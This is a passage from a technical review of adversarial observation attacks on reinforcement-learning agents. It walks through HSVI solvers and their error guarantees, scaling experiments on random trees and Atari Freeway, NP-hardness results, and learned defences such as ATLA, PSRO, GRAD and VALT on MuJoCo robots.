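The agent's policy comes from the lower bound. Each stored vector has instructions that give a probability for each next action and, for each action and observation, a mix of vectors to use afterwards. The agent starts with the vector that is best at $b$, follows its instructions, and switches to the vector they specify after the next observation. This guarantees at least $V_{LB}(b)$ against every adversary. The agent has to keep track of its current vector but not its current belief.

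An agent that tracked only its belief could do badly. In the two-step game, the computed adversary tells the truth in s2 one third of the time after A, so a report of s3 should leave the agent with $p = 0.4$, where B and C are equally good. Choosing C would earn the agent 0 on average against this adversary, but −0.5 against one that reports s3 in both states, because the agent's belief was correct only for the adversary it had assumed. With the vector $(2,-2)$, the agent plays B, which guarantees 0 whatever the adversary does.

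The policy that Kaplowitz and colleagues recovered plays A first and then B after reports of s2 or s3. They list no response to a report of s1, which the adversary could send from s3. Any response to that report is safe, because no action earns less than −2 in s3 and the vector already allows for a loss of 2.

At each stage, the adversary solves the upper-bound program at the agent's current belief and uses the resulting strategy. It then updates the belief from its own reporting probabilities and the agent's actual move. The adversary can safely track this belief because the update doesn't depend on the agent's policy. This strategy holds every agent policy to at most $V_{UB}(b)$.

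Since the two guarantees differ by at most $\epsilon$, neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching policies. The agent's exploitability is also at most $\epsilon$, because the value of the game lies between the two guarantees. This bound is tighter than the $2\epsilon$ that holds for $\epsilon$-Nash equilibria in general.

### Games with a fixed horizon

HSVI is designed for discounted games that never end. To solve a game that ends after $N$ steps, Kaplowitz and colleagues include the time step in the state. After the last step, the game moves to an absorbing state, where it stays and every reward is 0. They use a discount factor close to 1, such as 0.999, to approximate a game without discounting.

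A discount factor so close to 1 makes the termination condition extremely strict. With $\gamma = 0.999$, $1 - \sqrt{\gamma}$ is about 0.0005. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ the condition is therefore

$$D < \frac{0.0005^2 \times 0.01}{\hat R_{\max} - \hat R_{\min}} \approx \frac{2.5 \times 10^{-9}}{\hat R_{\max} - \hat R_{\min}}.$$

In the two-step game, the rewards run from −10 to 2, so $D$ would have to be about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. The unused penalty for C at the start makes this range three times as wide as it would otherwise be.

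Even with a reward range of 1 and only two possible states, about 800 million beliefs can be at least $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ apart from each other, and the proof allows trials to turn back at that many beliefs at each depth. It also allows a trial to continue for about 24,400 half-steps, although a two-step game ends after four. An implementation can avoid these long trials by setting both bounds to 0 in the absorbing state from the start, since no further reward is possible there. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Kaplowitz and colleagues found much better convergence in practice than the condition implies.

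$\gamma$ could not be exactly 1, because computing $L_0$ and $U_0$ would then require dividing by zero. In 2019, Horák and colleagues nevertheless expected HSVI to converge without discounting in a game that is certain to end. Their example was an attacker spreading through a computer network, where every machine is infected after a limited number of moves. This expectation is reasonable if the first bounds are finite, for instance $N$ times the smallest and largest rewards.

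Games without a fixed end are harder to solve. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* studies undiscounted games that last until play reaches a target state. It solves a series of depth-limited versions of the game and derives the depth needed for a given accuracy. In its tests on a pursuit game, it was not feasible to instead run the original HSVI with a discount factor very close to 1. The short games that Kaplowitz and colleagues solved probably avoid this difficulty because so few steps can earn a reward.

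For the two-step game with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the midpoint of the two bounds was within about $10^{-8}$ of the true value, 0. But a gap of 0.01 between the bounds guarantees only that the midpoint is within 0.005 of the true value.

A separate solver for Markovian policies returned 0.2496; without discounting, the value is 0.25. The solver's result is the min-max value, which a Markovian agent can't guarantee. The paper also gives 0.2496 as the exact discounted value, but discounting the second step once should give $0.25 \times 0.999 = 0.24975$. The paper's figure matches $0.25 \times 0.999^{3/2}$, which would result from using half-steps without dividing the rewards by $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

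The discount matters more over longer horizons. If each step can earn up to 1, discounting at 0.999 can lower the return by about 0.001 over two steps, 0.066 over 12 and 4.8 over 100. The guaranteed error of 0.01 applies to the discounted game, so by 12 steps discounting can introduce a larger error than the solver does.

Dividing the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ would remove this error, although the paper does not do this. The rewards can depend on the time step because the state already includes it. The division cancels the discount exactly, just as dividing by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ corrects for the half-steps, so $\gamma$ would no longer need to be close to 1. In a two-step game with original rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.25$ would give a largest transformed reward of 8, and the termination condition would be $D < 0.5^2 \times 0.01 / 8 \approx 0.0003$. That is more than 100,000 times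 looser than the condition with $\gamma = 0.999$.

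## How large a game can be solved with a guarantee

HSVI can in principle solve any finite SA-MDP to within any chosen error, but the number of situations the agent can face grows so quickly with the horizon that the largest games Kaplowitz and colleagues solved last only 10 or 12 steps.

### Random trees

Kaplowitz and colleagues ran their solver on randomly generated game trees to measure how the required computation grows. The agent has four actions at each step. The adversary can report the true state or either of its neighbours, with the first and last states counting as neighbours. Each run continued until the gap was below 0.01. The figures for depths 2 to 8 are averages over five random seeds, and the last row comes from a single run.

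| Depth | States | Trials | Time | Increase in time over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 6 | under 0.01 s | – |
| 4 | 743 | 28 | 0.08 s | – |
| 6 | 12,263 | 257 | 1.48 s | about 18 times |
| 8 | 196,583 | 2,564 | 52.49 s | about 35 times |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 18,000 | 2,200 s | about 42 times |

The depth-10 run took 37 minutes on one core of a laptop and used up to 8.6 GB of memory. According to the paper, running time grows by a factor of 20 to 30 for every two levels of depth, but the factors in the table get larger with depth. These factors are uncertain because the times at depth 8 had a standard deviation of 21 seconds and depth 10 was run only once.

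With four actions, two more levels multiply the number of states by about 16, and the running time grows by even more. The number of trials rises only by a factor of 7 to 10, but each trial takes about 0.12 seconds at depth 10, compared with 0.02 at depth 8, probably because the linear programs contain more stored vectors.

HSVI still avoids much of the tree. The depth-10 game has 1.4 million information sets, which are groups of situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Each trial follows a single path of about 20 half-steps, so 18,000 trials can reach at most about 360,000 information sets.

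If the time grew by another factor of 42, solving a game of depth 12 would take about 26 hours. If memory grew in proportion to the number of states, solving it would need almost 140 GB. Kaplowitz and colleagues name memory as the main constraint.

These runs used a discount factor of 0.99. If each step could earn up to 1, discounting could lower a ten-step return by up to 0.44, far more than the solver's error of 0.01.

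### Twelve steps of Atari Freeway

In many real environments, unlike in a random tree, different paths often lead to the same state, and a solver can then treat those paths as one. Kaplowitz and colleagues took advantage of this in Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken tries to cross a busy road. They held each action for 30 frames and limited the game to 12 steps, or about six seconds of play. They then used a procedure from earlier work on Atari games to list every state the agent could reach in that time and merge states that behave the same way.

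With the game's default settings, the adversary was powerless because play always began in the same state and a fixed sequence of actions was optimal whatever the agent saw. The same holds for any SA-MDP with deterministic transitions and a single known starting state, because the agent can work out the true state from its own past actions.

The researchers therefore added a hidden random start. They let the game run for a random length of time before the agent took over, and searched the resulting states for two that the adversary could pass off as each other. The reported screen had to be within a distance of 500 of the true one, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Spread evenly over the screen, this is a change of about 2.7 grey levels per pixel. The two states they found have screens 487 apart, and the game starts from each state with probability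 1/2.

When both players have memory, HSVI put the value between 0.8166 and 0.8169, and when neither does, the agent earns about 0.759. Without an adversary the agent earns 0.857, so the adversary reduces the agent's reward by 0.040 if both players have memory and by 0.098 if neither does.

The number of information sets is a much better guide to solving time than the number of steps. After merging, Freeway has 5,242 information sets, and the solver took only 2.07 seconds on it. The random tree of depth 8 has 87,375. A tree of depth 6 should have about a sixteenth as many, roughly the same as Freeway, and it takes 1.48 seconds.

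Very little is hidden from the agent in this game. If everything after the start is deterministic, as the fixed optimal sequence suggests, an agent with memory only needs to learn which of two screens it started from.

Kaplowitz and colleagues say the return is higher because memory helps the agent detect false reports. But memory could also help without detection, by letting the agent count steps and follow a fixed plan, as in the three-state game. Computing the best return from a fixed sequence of actions with this random start would show which explanation is right. If that return is close to 0.817, detection adds little.

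The memoryless figure, 0.759, is also less certain than the other two. The paper calls it approximate and gives no error bound. It could be an estimate of either the max-min or the min-max between Markovian players, which can differ, as they do in the two-step game. If it is the max-min, which is what a memoryless agent can guarantee, it could not have exceeded 0.817, because an agent with memory can ignore it and an adversary needs no memory against a memoryless agent. If it is the min-max, it could have been above or below 0.817.

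The experiment shows that the method works on a game taken from real software, and that memory can matter in a game that nobody designed to show this. It gives little evidence about how often memory matters or by how much. The researchers tested only one pair of starting screens, which they chose because the two were easy to confuse. A different pair, or a longer stretch of the game, which normally lasts over two minutes, could give a larger gap or none.

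An attacker who can change pixels freely is also stronger than the adversary in this game, which can only show screens that belong to other states. With the same limit of 500, a free attacker could make two screens up to about 1,000 apart look identical by showing a picture halfway between them. The agent could therefore guarantee at most 0.817 against such an attacker.

### Why false observations make the problem hard

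Better software can reduce the computation needed, but probably no algorithm is fast on every SA-MDP. McMahan and colleagues proved that finding an agent policy within $\epsilon$ of the best is NP-hard when the adversary can alter observations. This holds for any $\epsilon$ above zero, even if both players must use Markovian policies.

Their proof shows that any algorithm for SA-MDPs could also solve POMDPs.

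1. Take any POMDP. If its observations are random, make the observation part of the state, so that each state produces one fixed observation $o(s)$. This enlarges the problem only polynomially.
2. Build an SA-MDP with the same states, actions, rewards and transitions, and let $B(s)$ contain only $o(s)$.
3. The adversary now has exactly one allowed report in each state. The agent's best policy in the SA-MDP is therefore its best policy in the POMDP.

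Known hardness results for POMDPs then also apply. McMahan and colleagues cite hardness results for finding approximately optimal deterministic Markovian policies and exactly optimal stationary policies that may be randomised.

The adversary in this construction has no choices, so the difficulty comes entirely from the agent not seeing the state. The problem remains hard even if the agent has no memory. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so particular games can still be easy. The two-state car game took a single trial to solve, and Freeway took two seconds.

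The problem becomes much easier if the agent always sees the true state and the adversary attacks something else. Suppose the adversary can replace the agent's action $a$ with another from an allowed set $B(s,a)$. With a finite horizon, the best guarantee from step $h$ onwards is

$$V_h(s) = \max_{a} \min_{a' \in B(s,a)} \Big[ R(s,a') + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a')\, V_{h+1}(s') \Big].$$

The calculation uses backward induction, starting at the last step and working backwards. The adversary sees the agent's action before it responds, so neither player gains anything by randomising, and the algorithm can try every combination of moves. Attacks on the rewards or on the true state add further minimisations of the same kind. McMahan and colleagues proved that the calculation takes polynomial time, even if the adversary's goal isn't only to minimise the agent's return. For zero-sum games with an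 infinite horizon, a stationary policy is optimal and also takes polynomial time to find.

The toy road has seven cells, three actions and at most three replacements for each action, so ten steps of backward induction need at most $10 \times 7 \times 3 \times 3 = 630$ evaluations. If the adversary falsifies readings instead, the agent can face trillions of histories within ten steps.

When the agent sees the state, the algorithm stores only one number per state and time step, instead of a function over all possible beliefs.

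### When the adversary has blind spots too

The adversary in an SA-MDP sees everything, but a real attacker may not. For example, someone broadcasting false satellite signals may not know what a car's wheel sensors measure. A guarantee computed against an all-seeing adversary still holds against this attacker, but it may be lower than necessary. Solvers for general zero-sum partially observable stochastic games, which include SA-MDPs as a special case, allow both players to have private information.

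Most of the recent solvers take the viewpoint of an imaginary planner who chooses both players' rules in advance. Instead of the agent's belief, the planner tracks an occupancy state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state and both players' histories. Neither player sees the occupancy state during play, and the number of histories it covers grows exponentially with the horizon.

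Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, gave the first version of HSVI for these games and proved that it reaches an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium in finite time. They tested it on five games with two to four states, aiming for a gap of 1% of the largest possible range of returns. Within an hour, it solved one game over six steps, three over three steps and one over two steps.

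An older exact method, which writes the whole game as one linear program, was at least as fast as HSVI on every game it finished. It solved four steps of a game about recycling robots in 13 seconds, while HSVI still had a gap of 4.9% after an hour.

Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2024), in *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs*, traced much of this computation to how the algorithm improves its bounds. Each update solves a linear program that, if nothing is left out, has up to one constraint for each deterministic rule the opponent could follow at that step. An opponent with two actions and two observations has 64 possible histories after three steps, and therefore $2^{64}$ such rules, or about 18 quintillion. Delage and colleagues kept the program manageable by including only the rules the algorithm had already come across. The 2024 update instead finds the opponent's best reply separately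 for each history, so its size depends on the number of histories, which is far smaller than the number of rules but still grows exponentially with the horizon.

Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, used this idea in a point-based method, which improves the value only at a sample of points. They also proved a bound on the exploitability of the resulting policy. For a game with steps numbered from 0 to $\ell$, the bound is

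$$\frac{4m\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[1 + (\ell+1)\gamma^{\ell+2} - (\ell+2)\gamma^{\ell+1}\Big],$$

where $m$ is the largest absolute reward and $\delta$ is the greatest distance from any reachable point to the nearest sampled one. For ten steps and $\gamma$ close to 1, this is about $220\,m\delta$. With rewards no larger than 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would require $\delta$ to be below 0.00005. Sampling that densely is hopeless in a space with so many dimensions.

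The researchers measured exploitability directly instead of relying on the bound. The most reliable of their three variants had an exploitability of at most 0.04 in all five games they ran for seven steps. They reported no exploitability figures for their method at ten steps. In one four-step pursuit game, the three variants had exploitabilities of 6, 9 and 95, so the method can fail badly. Two of the variants discard points or functions to save time, and Escudie and colleagues warn that discarding both can void the guarantee.

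*An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, by Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), speeds up each update by having the planner choose one player's rule and then the other's, although the players still move simultaneously in the game. Each update takes time polynomial in the amount of stored information. This is compatible with NP-hardness because the stored information can itself grow exponentially. The method has the same exploitability bounds as the 2025 one.

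*Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, October 2026) presents an algorithm that keeps one policy for each player and improves both along the paths those policies produce. It blends each improvement into the current policy instead of replacing the policy, and it adds some random exploration. The algorithm converges to an equilibrium if its updates are exact, it explores enough and several technical conditions hold. If it stops after finitely many updates, there is no guaranteed bound on its error.

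The table compares the three methods on Adversarial Tiger, a two-state game based on a puzzle about which of two doors hides a tiger. Each cell gives the time and the exploitability.

| Steps | Point-based method of 2025 | Sequential version, February 2026 | Conservative policy iteration, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 s, 0.00 | 0.15 s, 0.00 | 0.2 s, 0.00 |
| 5 | 51 s, 0.00 | 30 s, 0.00 | 82 s, 0.05 |
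| 7 | 485 s, 0.02 | 264 s, 0.00 | 248 s, 0.13 |
| 10 | 7,648 s, 0.05 | 287 s, 0.02 | 824 s, 0.24 |

The first two columns come from the February paper and the third from the October paper, so small differences in time mean little. The difference in exploitability at ten steps seems more meaningful. The October paper compares its algorithm with the 2025 method but not with the faster sequential version.

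Conservative policy iteration reaches much longer horizons than the sequential method. On a four-state game about sharing a communication channel, it ran for 100 steps in 32 minutes, with an estimated exploitability of 0.03 and a value of 1.06. On 100 steps of the recycling game, the estimated exploitability was 0.68, about 14% of the value of 4.9. The sequential method's longest run was 14 steps of Adversarial Tiger, with an exploitability of 0.18.

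None of these papers tests an observation attack, and their results are hard to apply to one. Many of the benchmarks have only two to four states, and several are cooperative problems that the researchers made competitive by reversing one player's reward. The random trees that Kaplowitz and colleagues solved have millions of states but are at most ten steps deep.

In a game where one player sees everything, the occupancy state reduces to an ordinary belief, as Escudie and colleagues noted in 2024. The general solvers would then avoid most of the extra computation needed when both players have private information. Their results would also be easier to check, because finding the adversary's best response requires solving only an MDP, rather than the POMDP that must be solved for either player in a general game.

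Kaplowitz and colleagues expect that any solver for one-sided games could replace HSVI in their method, though the user might lose HSVI's guarantee. Their random trees and the Freeway game would be good first tests, because HSVI has already bounded the values that another solver should find.

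## Learning approximate equilibria in large environments

HSVI needs a list of states, which many environments don't have. For example, the state of Ant, a four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator, consists of 111 numbers that vary continuously. For such environments, researchers represent both players' policies as neural networks and train them by reinforcement learning. Each network can learn a good response to the other, but nobody knows how far that response is from the best one, so the policies lack the two bounds that HSVI provides.

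### Alternating training

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained the two networks in turn, a method they called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). Its inputs are an environment, the number of rounds and the amount of experience to collect at each turn.

1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the agent against it, record the reports, actions and rewards, and update the agent to raise its return.
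3. Freeze the agent. Run the adversary against it, record the true states, the reports and the negative of the agent's rewards, and update the adversary to lower the agent's return.
4. Go back to step 2 until the rounds run out.

Each update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes a policy in small steps to make successful actions more likely. Zhang and colleagues made one update per turn, so neither network reached a best response before the other changed. Under $B(s)$, the adversary could shift each number in the observation by up to a fixed amount, between 0.05 and 0.15 depending on the robot. Training ended after 5 million simulated steps, or 10 million for Ant. The final pair is not guaranteed to be close to an equilibrium.

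The agent faces a POMDP in step 2, unlike the adversary in step 3, which faces an MDP, so the agent's best policy may need memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared memoryless networks with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. They trained 21 agents for each setup and reported the one with median robustness. The table shows each reported agent's lowest average return under six kinds of attack, including attacks by 100 to 200 adversaries trained against that agent alone.

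| Robot | Ordinary training, no memory | Ordinary training, LSTM | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, LSTM | ATLA, LSTM and smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |

Without an attack, the agents in the first column earn between 3,167 and 7,117. Memory alone helps little, but with alternating training the LSTM agent does better on all four robots. The experiment doesn't show why. The LSTM could be detecting false reports, averaging out errors or counting steps. Returns also varied a lot between episodes. On HalfCheetah, for example, the memoryless ATLA agent averaged 2,170 with a standard deviation of 2,097.

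On Ant, most of the improvement came from the smoothness penalty, which discourages the network from reacting strongly to small changes in its input. However, *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists a return of only 220 on Ant for the agent trained with this penalty under PA-AD, a newer attack that first chooses how to push the agent's action and then computes a false observation that has this effect. The agent's return against the adversaries of 2021 was 3,765.

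### Why taking turns can fail

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed that repeatedly retraining two players against each other does not always converge, even in simple zero-sum games. Its opponents act in the environment rather than falsify observations, but the difficulty is the same. One of its test games is matching pennies, in which both players choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time.

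Suppose the agent is the first player and each side in turn plays a best response to the other's latest policy. If the agent plays heads, the adversary switches to tails. The agent then switches to tails, the adversary switches to heads, and the agent switches back to heads. Whoever moved last always wins, so the process never reaches an equilibrium.

Smaller steps don't solve this. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the agent and the adversary play heads, and write $x = 2p - 1$ and $y = 2q - 1$. The agent's expected payoff is then $xy$. If each player in turn follows the slope of its own payoff with step size $\eta$, one round of training is

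$$x \leftarrow x + \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \eta x,$$

where the second update uses the new $x$. The quantity $x^2 + \eta xy + y^2$ is the same after every round, so the pair circles the equilibrium at $x = y = 0$ without approaching it. With $\eta = 0.1$, $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.5$ at the start, one circle takes about 63 rounds, and $p$ swings between 0.75 and 0.25. The agent's exploitability is $|x|$, so it can be anything from 0 to 0.5 depending on when training stops. But the average of each player's policies over a full circle is close to a fair toss, so it can help to keep the old policies.

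The two-state car game has the same cycle. An agent that trusts the reports does worst against an adversary that always lies. The agent's best response to constant lying is to invert every report, the adversary's best response to inversion is to tell the truth, and the agent then goes back to trusting the reports. Driving straight regardless of the report has the highest robust value, 5.5, when both starting states are equally likely. But it is never a best response to an adversary that always lies or always tells the truth, so an agent playing exact best responses in this cycle never tries it.

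It is hard to tell whether the MuJoCo agents cycled. Zhang and colleagues wrote that training reliably converged, and their agents mostly became more robust over time. But under one fixed type of attack, the reward of the Hopper agent with the smoothness penalty fell from 3,181 after 80% of training to 2,244 at the end. The standard deviations were around 600, so the drop could be either a cycle or noise.

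Recent work reports the same difficulty in a related game, where the adversary acts on the environment. *UACER* (2025) attributes unstable training to the two players changing at the same time. To make training steadier, it combines several critics, which are networks that estimate future rewards. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that such a game always has an equilibrium if its states and actions are finite. That result doesn't ensure that training finds the equilibrium, and the two-step game showed that there may be none when observations are falsified and the players are memoryless.

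### Keeping a population of policies

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017, keeps every policy it has trained and lets each player mix them. It adapts double oracle, an older algorithm that uses exact best responses, to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Its inputs are a tolerance and at least one policy for each player.

1. Play every agent policy against every adversary policy, and enter the average returns in a matrix.
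2. Solve the matrix as a small zero-sum game. The solution gives each player a mix, meaning a probability for each of its policies.
3. Train a new agent policy against the adversary's mix, and a new adversary policy against the agent's mix.
4. Estimate how much each new policy gains over the current mixes. Stop if the two gains add up to less than the tolerance. Otherwise, add the new policies and go back to step 1.

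A player using a mix draws one policy at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end.

The car game illustrates one round. Suppose both starting states are equally likely, the agent has learned to trust or invert the reports, and the adversary has learned to tell the truth or lie. The returns follow from the values already computed for this game.

| | Truth | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9.5 | 1.2 |
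| Invert | 1.2 | 9.5 |

Both players should mix evenly, for an expected return of 5.35. Next, each player looks for a best response to the other's mix.

The agent can't tell whether its adversary is truthful or lying, because a car in its lane with true reports produces the same record as a car on the shoulder with false reports, whatever the agent does. Its best response is to drive straight, which gives a return of 5.5.

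The adversary can learn much more. It knows which report it sent, so the agent's first action reveals whether the agent trusts or inverts. From the second step on, the adversary can use the worst attack for that policy. Starting in the lane, the agent's expected return is

$$\tfrac12(1 + 0.9 \times 1.4) + \tfrac12(0.5 + 0.9 \times 1) = 1.83.$$

From the shoulder it is 1.13, so the average is 1.48, far below 5.35. The adversary needs memory to find this response, even though every policy in the agent's mix is stationary, so a memoryless adversary network would make the mix look safer than it is.

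Suppose this new adversary sends a true report at the first step. With both new policies added, the matrix becomes the following.

| | Truth | Lie | Identify, then attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9.5 | 1.2 | 1.76 |
| Invert | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.20 |
| Always straight | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

In one solution of the matrix, the agent always drives straight and the adversary mixes truth and lies evenly. Neither player can improve on this with any policy, even one outside the matrix, so the algorithm stops at the true value of 5.5. The matrix has other solutions, and the algorithm might need more rounds if the solver returned one of those.

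With exact best responses, the process must end at an equilibrium if each player has finitely many deterministic policies, because every round that hasn't reached one adds a new policy. In the worst case, though, the process must add every policy, and the agent has about 2.1 million even in the two-step version of the three-state game.

Guo and colleagues use a smaller population. They keep two pairs of policies, repeatedly train each policy against the strongest opponent in the population, and select the strongest policy for each side after a fixed number of rounds. They give a proof that this converges to an approximate equilibrium if the value function is smooth and the learning rate is bounded. They explain the method with an inequality, which shows that an update narrows the gap between the two players while their opponents stay fixed. But a different opponent may be the strongest after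 the update, so this inequality alone doesn't show that the gap keeps shrinking.

### GRAD and falsifications that change slowly

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, applied PSRO to attacks on MuJoCo robots under the name GRAD. They argued that real disturbances rarely reverse from one moment to the next. Wind that blows from the north-west now will probably do so a second later. They therefore limited both the size of the falsification and how fast it can change. If $d^t = o^t - s^t$ is the error in the report at time $t$, the adversary must satisfy

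$$\|d^t\| \le \epsilon_{\text{size}} \quad\text{and}\quad \|d^{t+1} - d^t\| \le \epsilon_{\text{change}}.$$

The second limit was usually a fifth of the first, so the adversary needed ten steps to go from the largest error in one direction to the largest in the other. If the second limit is at least twice the first, it has no effect. The second limit also makes the allowed reports depend on the previous error, so the game fits the SA-MDP definition only if the state includes that error.

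Any attack available to an adversary with both limits is also available to one with only the first, so adding the second limit never makes the best attack more harmful. Yet in a test on a robust agent called WocaR-PPO, trained adversaries did less damage as Liang and colleagues loosened the second limit. The less restricted adversaries had evidently missed attacks available to them. Searching a smaller set of attacks can therefore help an adversary's training, and a robustness score measured against a standard trained adversary may be too high.

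GRAD follows the PSRO loop, with LSTM networks for both players. It trains each new policy for many updates against opponents drawn from the other player's current mix of policies, then returns both players' final mixes. The researchers tested it on five robots. For each configuration, they trained ten agents, selected the one with median robustness and trained new adversaries against it from scratch. Under slowly changing false observations, GRAD agents received 45% more reward on average than the strongest alternative. When the adversary could also alter actions, again with slow changes, the advantage was at least 10% and reached 30% on several robots.

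A further test applied the limit on change to the average error over the last ten steps. In the table below, PA-ATLA-PPO means alternating training with the PA-AD attack.

| Robot | PA-ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

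GRAD's lead over the better alternative ranges from 5% on HalfCheetah to 36% on Humanoid. Some of this lead may come from extra training rather than from the population, because GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps depending on the robot, while the alternating-training baselines trained for 2 or 10 million. Training took about 20 hours on one V100 graphics processor for the simpler robots and 40 hours for Ant and Humanoid.

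Kaplowitz and colleagues describe this work as approximately solving a partially observable game by computing equilibria. "Approximate" has a weaker meaning here than in HSVI, because GRAD's test for convergence relies on its own learned policies.

1. Suppose each learned best response earns within $\epsilon/4$ of what a true best response would earn.
2. Suppose training has reached a point where the two learned responses together gain less than $\epsilon/2$ over the current mixes.
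3. The true best responses then gain less than $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/4 + \epsilon/4 = \epsilon$ together, so the mixes form an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

For an error of 100 points, the measured gains must add up to less than 50, and each learned response must be within 25 points of the best. The first condition is easy to check, but checking the second requires knowing the best response, which training was supposed to find. Past results give little reason to assume that learned responses are that close to the best. On Ant, PA-AD lowered the 2021 agent's return by over 3,500 points more than earlier adversaries had.

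The proof that GRAD eventually reaches such a point assumes a fixed horizon and finitely many actions, so that only finitely many deterministic policies exist. That also requires finitely many possible observations. MuJoCo robots have continuous actions and observations, so the proof doesn't apply to the experiments. GRAD's mixes are best understood as an equilibrium among the policies it has trained, supported by tests against some new policies.

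### One critic for both players

Training an adversary network takes substantial resources because the network needs its own experience. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by computing the adversary from the agent's critic. The method is also off-policy, meaning it can learn from stored experience that older versions of the agent collected.

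Let $Q(s,a)$ be the agent's expected return if the true state is $s$, it takes action $a$, and the attacks continue afterwards. Leaving aside the extra terms that the method adds for randomness, the value to the adversary of sending report $o$ is

$$Q_2(s,o) = -\sum_a \pi_1(a \mid o)\, Q(s,a).$$

In the car game, suppose the agent trusts the reports and the adversary always lies. In the lane, driving straight is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 1.4 = 2.26$ to the agent and turning is worth 1.4. The agent drives straight after a true report and turns after a false one, so the adversary can use the agent's values to determine that lying is better, without learning its own. This requires a critic that takes the true state as input, which a simulator can provide. The agent's policy still receives only the reports.

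For a continuous observation, comparing every possible report is impossible. Nakanishi and colleagues therefore use a softer adversary, which favours harmful reports but doesn't always choose the worst one. If $V(s,o)$ is the agent's expected return after report $o$, and all reports in $B(s)$ are equally likely by default, one version sends report $o$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{-V(s,o)/\alpha}.$$

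A smaller $\alpha$ makes the adversary more harmful. For the two lane values above, it would send a false report 70% of the time if $\alpha$ were 1 and almost always if $\alpha$ were 0.1. This version, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to match these probabilities. The other version, VALT-EPS, searches numerically for the most harmful report, sends it with a fixed probability, and otherwise sends a random one.

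The inputs are an environment, a limit on falsification, a setting for the adversary's harshness and an empty store of experience.

1. Run the agent, falsifying some or all of its observations, and store the true states, actions and rewards.
2. Draw past steps from the store and update the critic, assuming that the soft adversary chooses the next report.
3. Update the adversary from the critic.
4. Update the agent's policy against that adversary, and go back to step 1 until the step limit.

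Nakanishi and colleagues proved that evaluation converges for both kinds of adversary when the agent's policy is fixed. They also state that updating the agent against a fixed adversary improves it in every state. This update requires a single policy that fits best in every true state at once. Such a policy may not exist when the adversary makes several states look alike, as in the three-state game. They do not prove that the agent and adversary converge together.

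In the experiments, the agent learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. The researchers also built SAC-PPO, in which an SAC agent and a separate PPO adversary take turns training. The table gives the lowest average return under any attack, with the number of simulated training steps in brackets.

| Robot | ATLA | SAC-PPO | SAC with smoothness penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
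|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,504 (10m) | 1,823 (6m) | 2,026 (1m) | 4,647 (1m) | 3,584 (1m) |
| Hopper | 1,806 (10m) | 3,198 (5.5m) | 2,947 (0.5m) | 3,212 (0.5m) | 2,986 (0.5m) |
| Walker2d | 2,359 (10m) | 1,343 (6.5m) | 5,180 (1.5m) | 3,442 (1.5m) | 4,981 (1.5m) |
| Ant | 2,408 (20m) | −354 (13m) | 68 (3m) | 1,487 (3m) | 2,757 (3m) |

VALT needs about 7 to 20 times fewer steps than ATLA, but much of that reduction comes from SAC. The comparison with SAC-PPO isolates the effect of the shared critic, which saves 5 million steps on three of the robots and 10 million on Ant.

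The gains in robustness are less consistent. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS had a clear lead, but VALT-SOFT was barely ahead of ATLA. On Hopper, SAC without a defence already earned 2,979 in its worst test, and on Walker2d the smoothness penalty alone did better than VALT. On Ant, PPO with a smoothness penalty earned 3,196, more than either version of VALT, although it used 10 million steps. The attacks also differed slightly between the SAC and PPO agents, since only SAC has an action-value critic that an attacker can use.

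Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that VALT does better than SAC-PPO because a softer adversary makes training more stable. They liken the result to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always. They may well be right, but an agent trained this way prepares for an adversary weaker than the worst one. Performance also depended on the training data. On Ant, VALT-SOFT failed when all the stored experience came from attacked observations, while an even mix of attacked and unaltered ones generally worked well.

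### Choosing among policies after deployment

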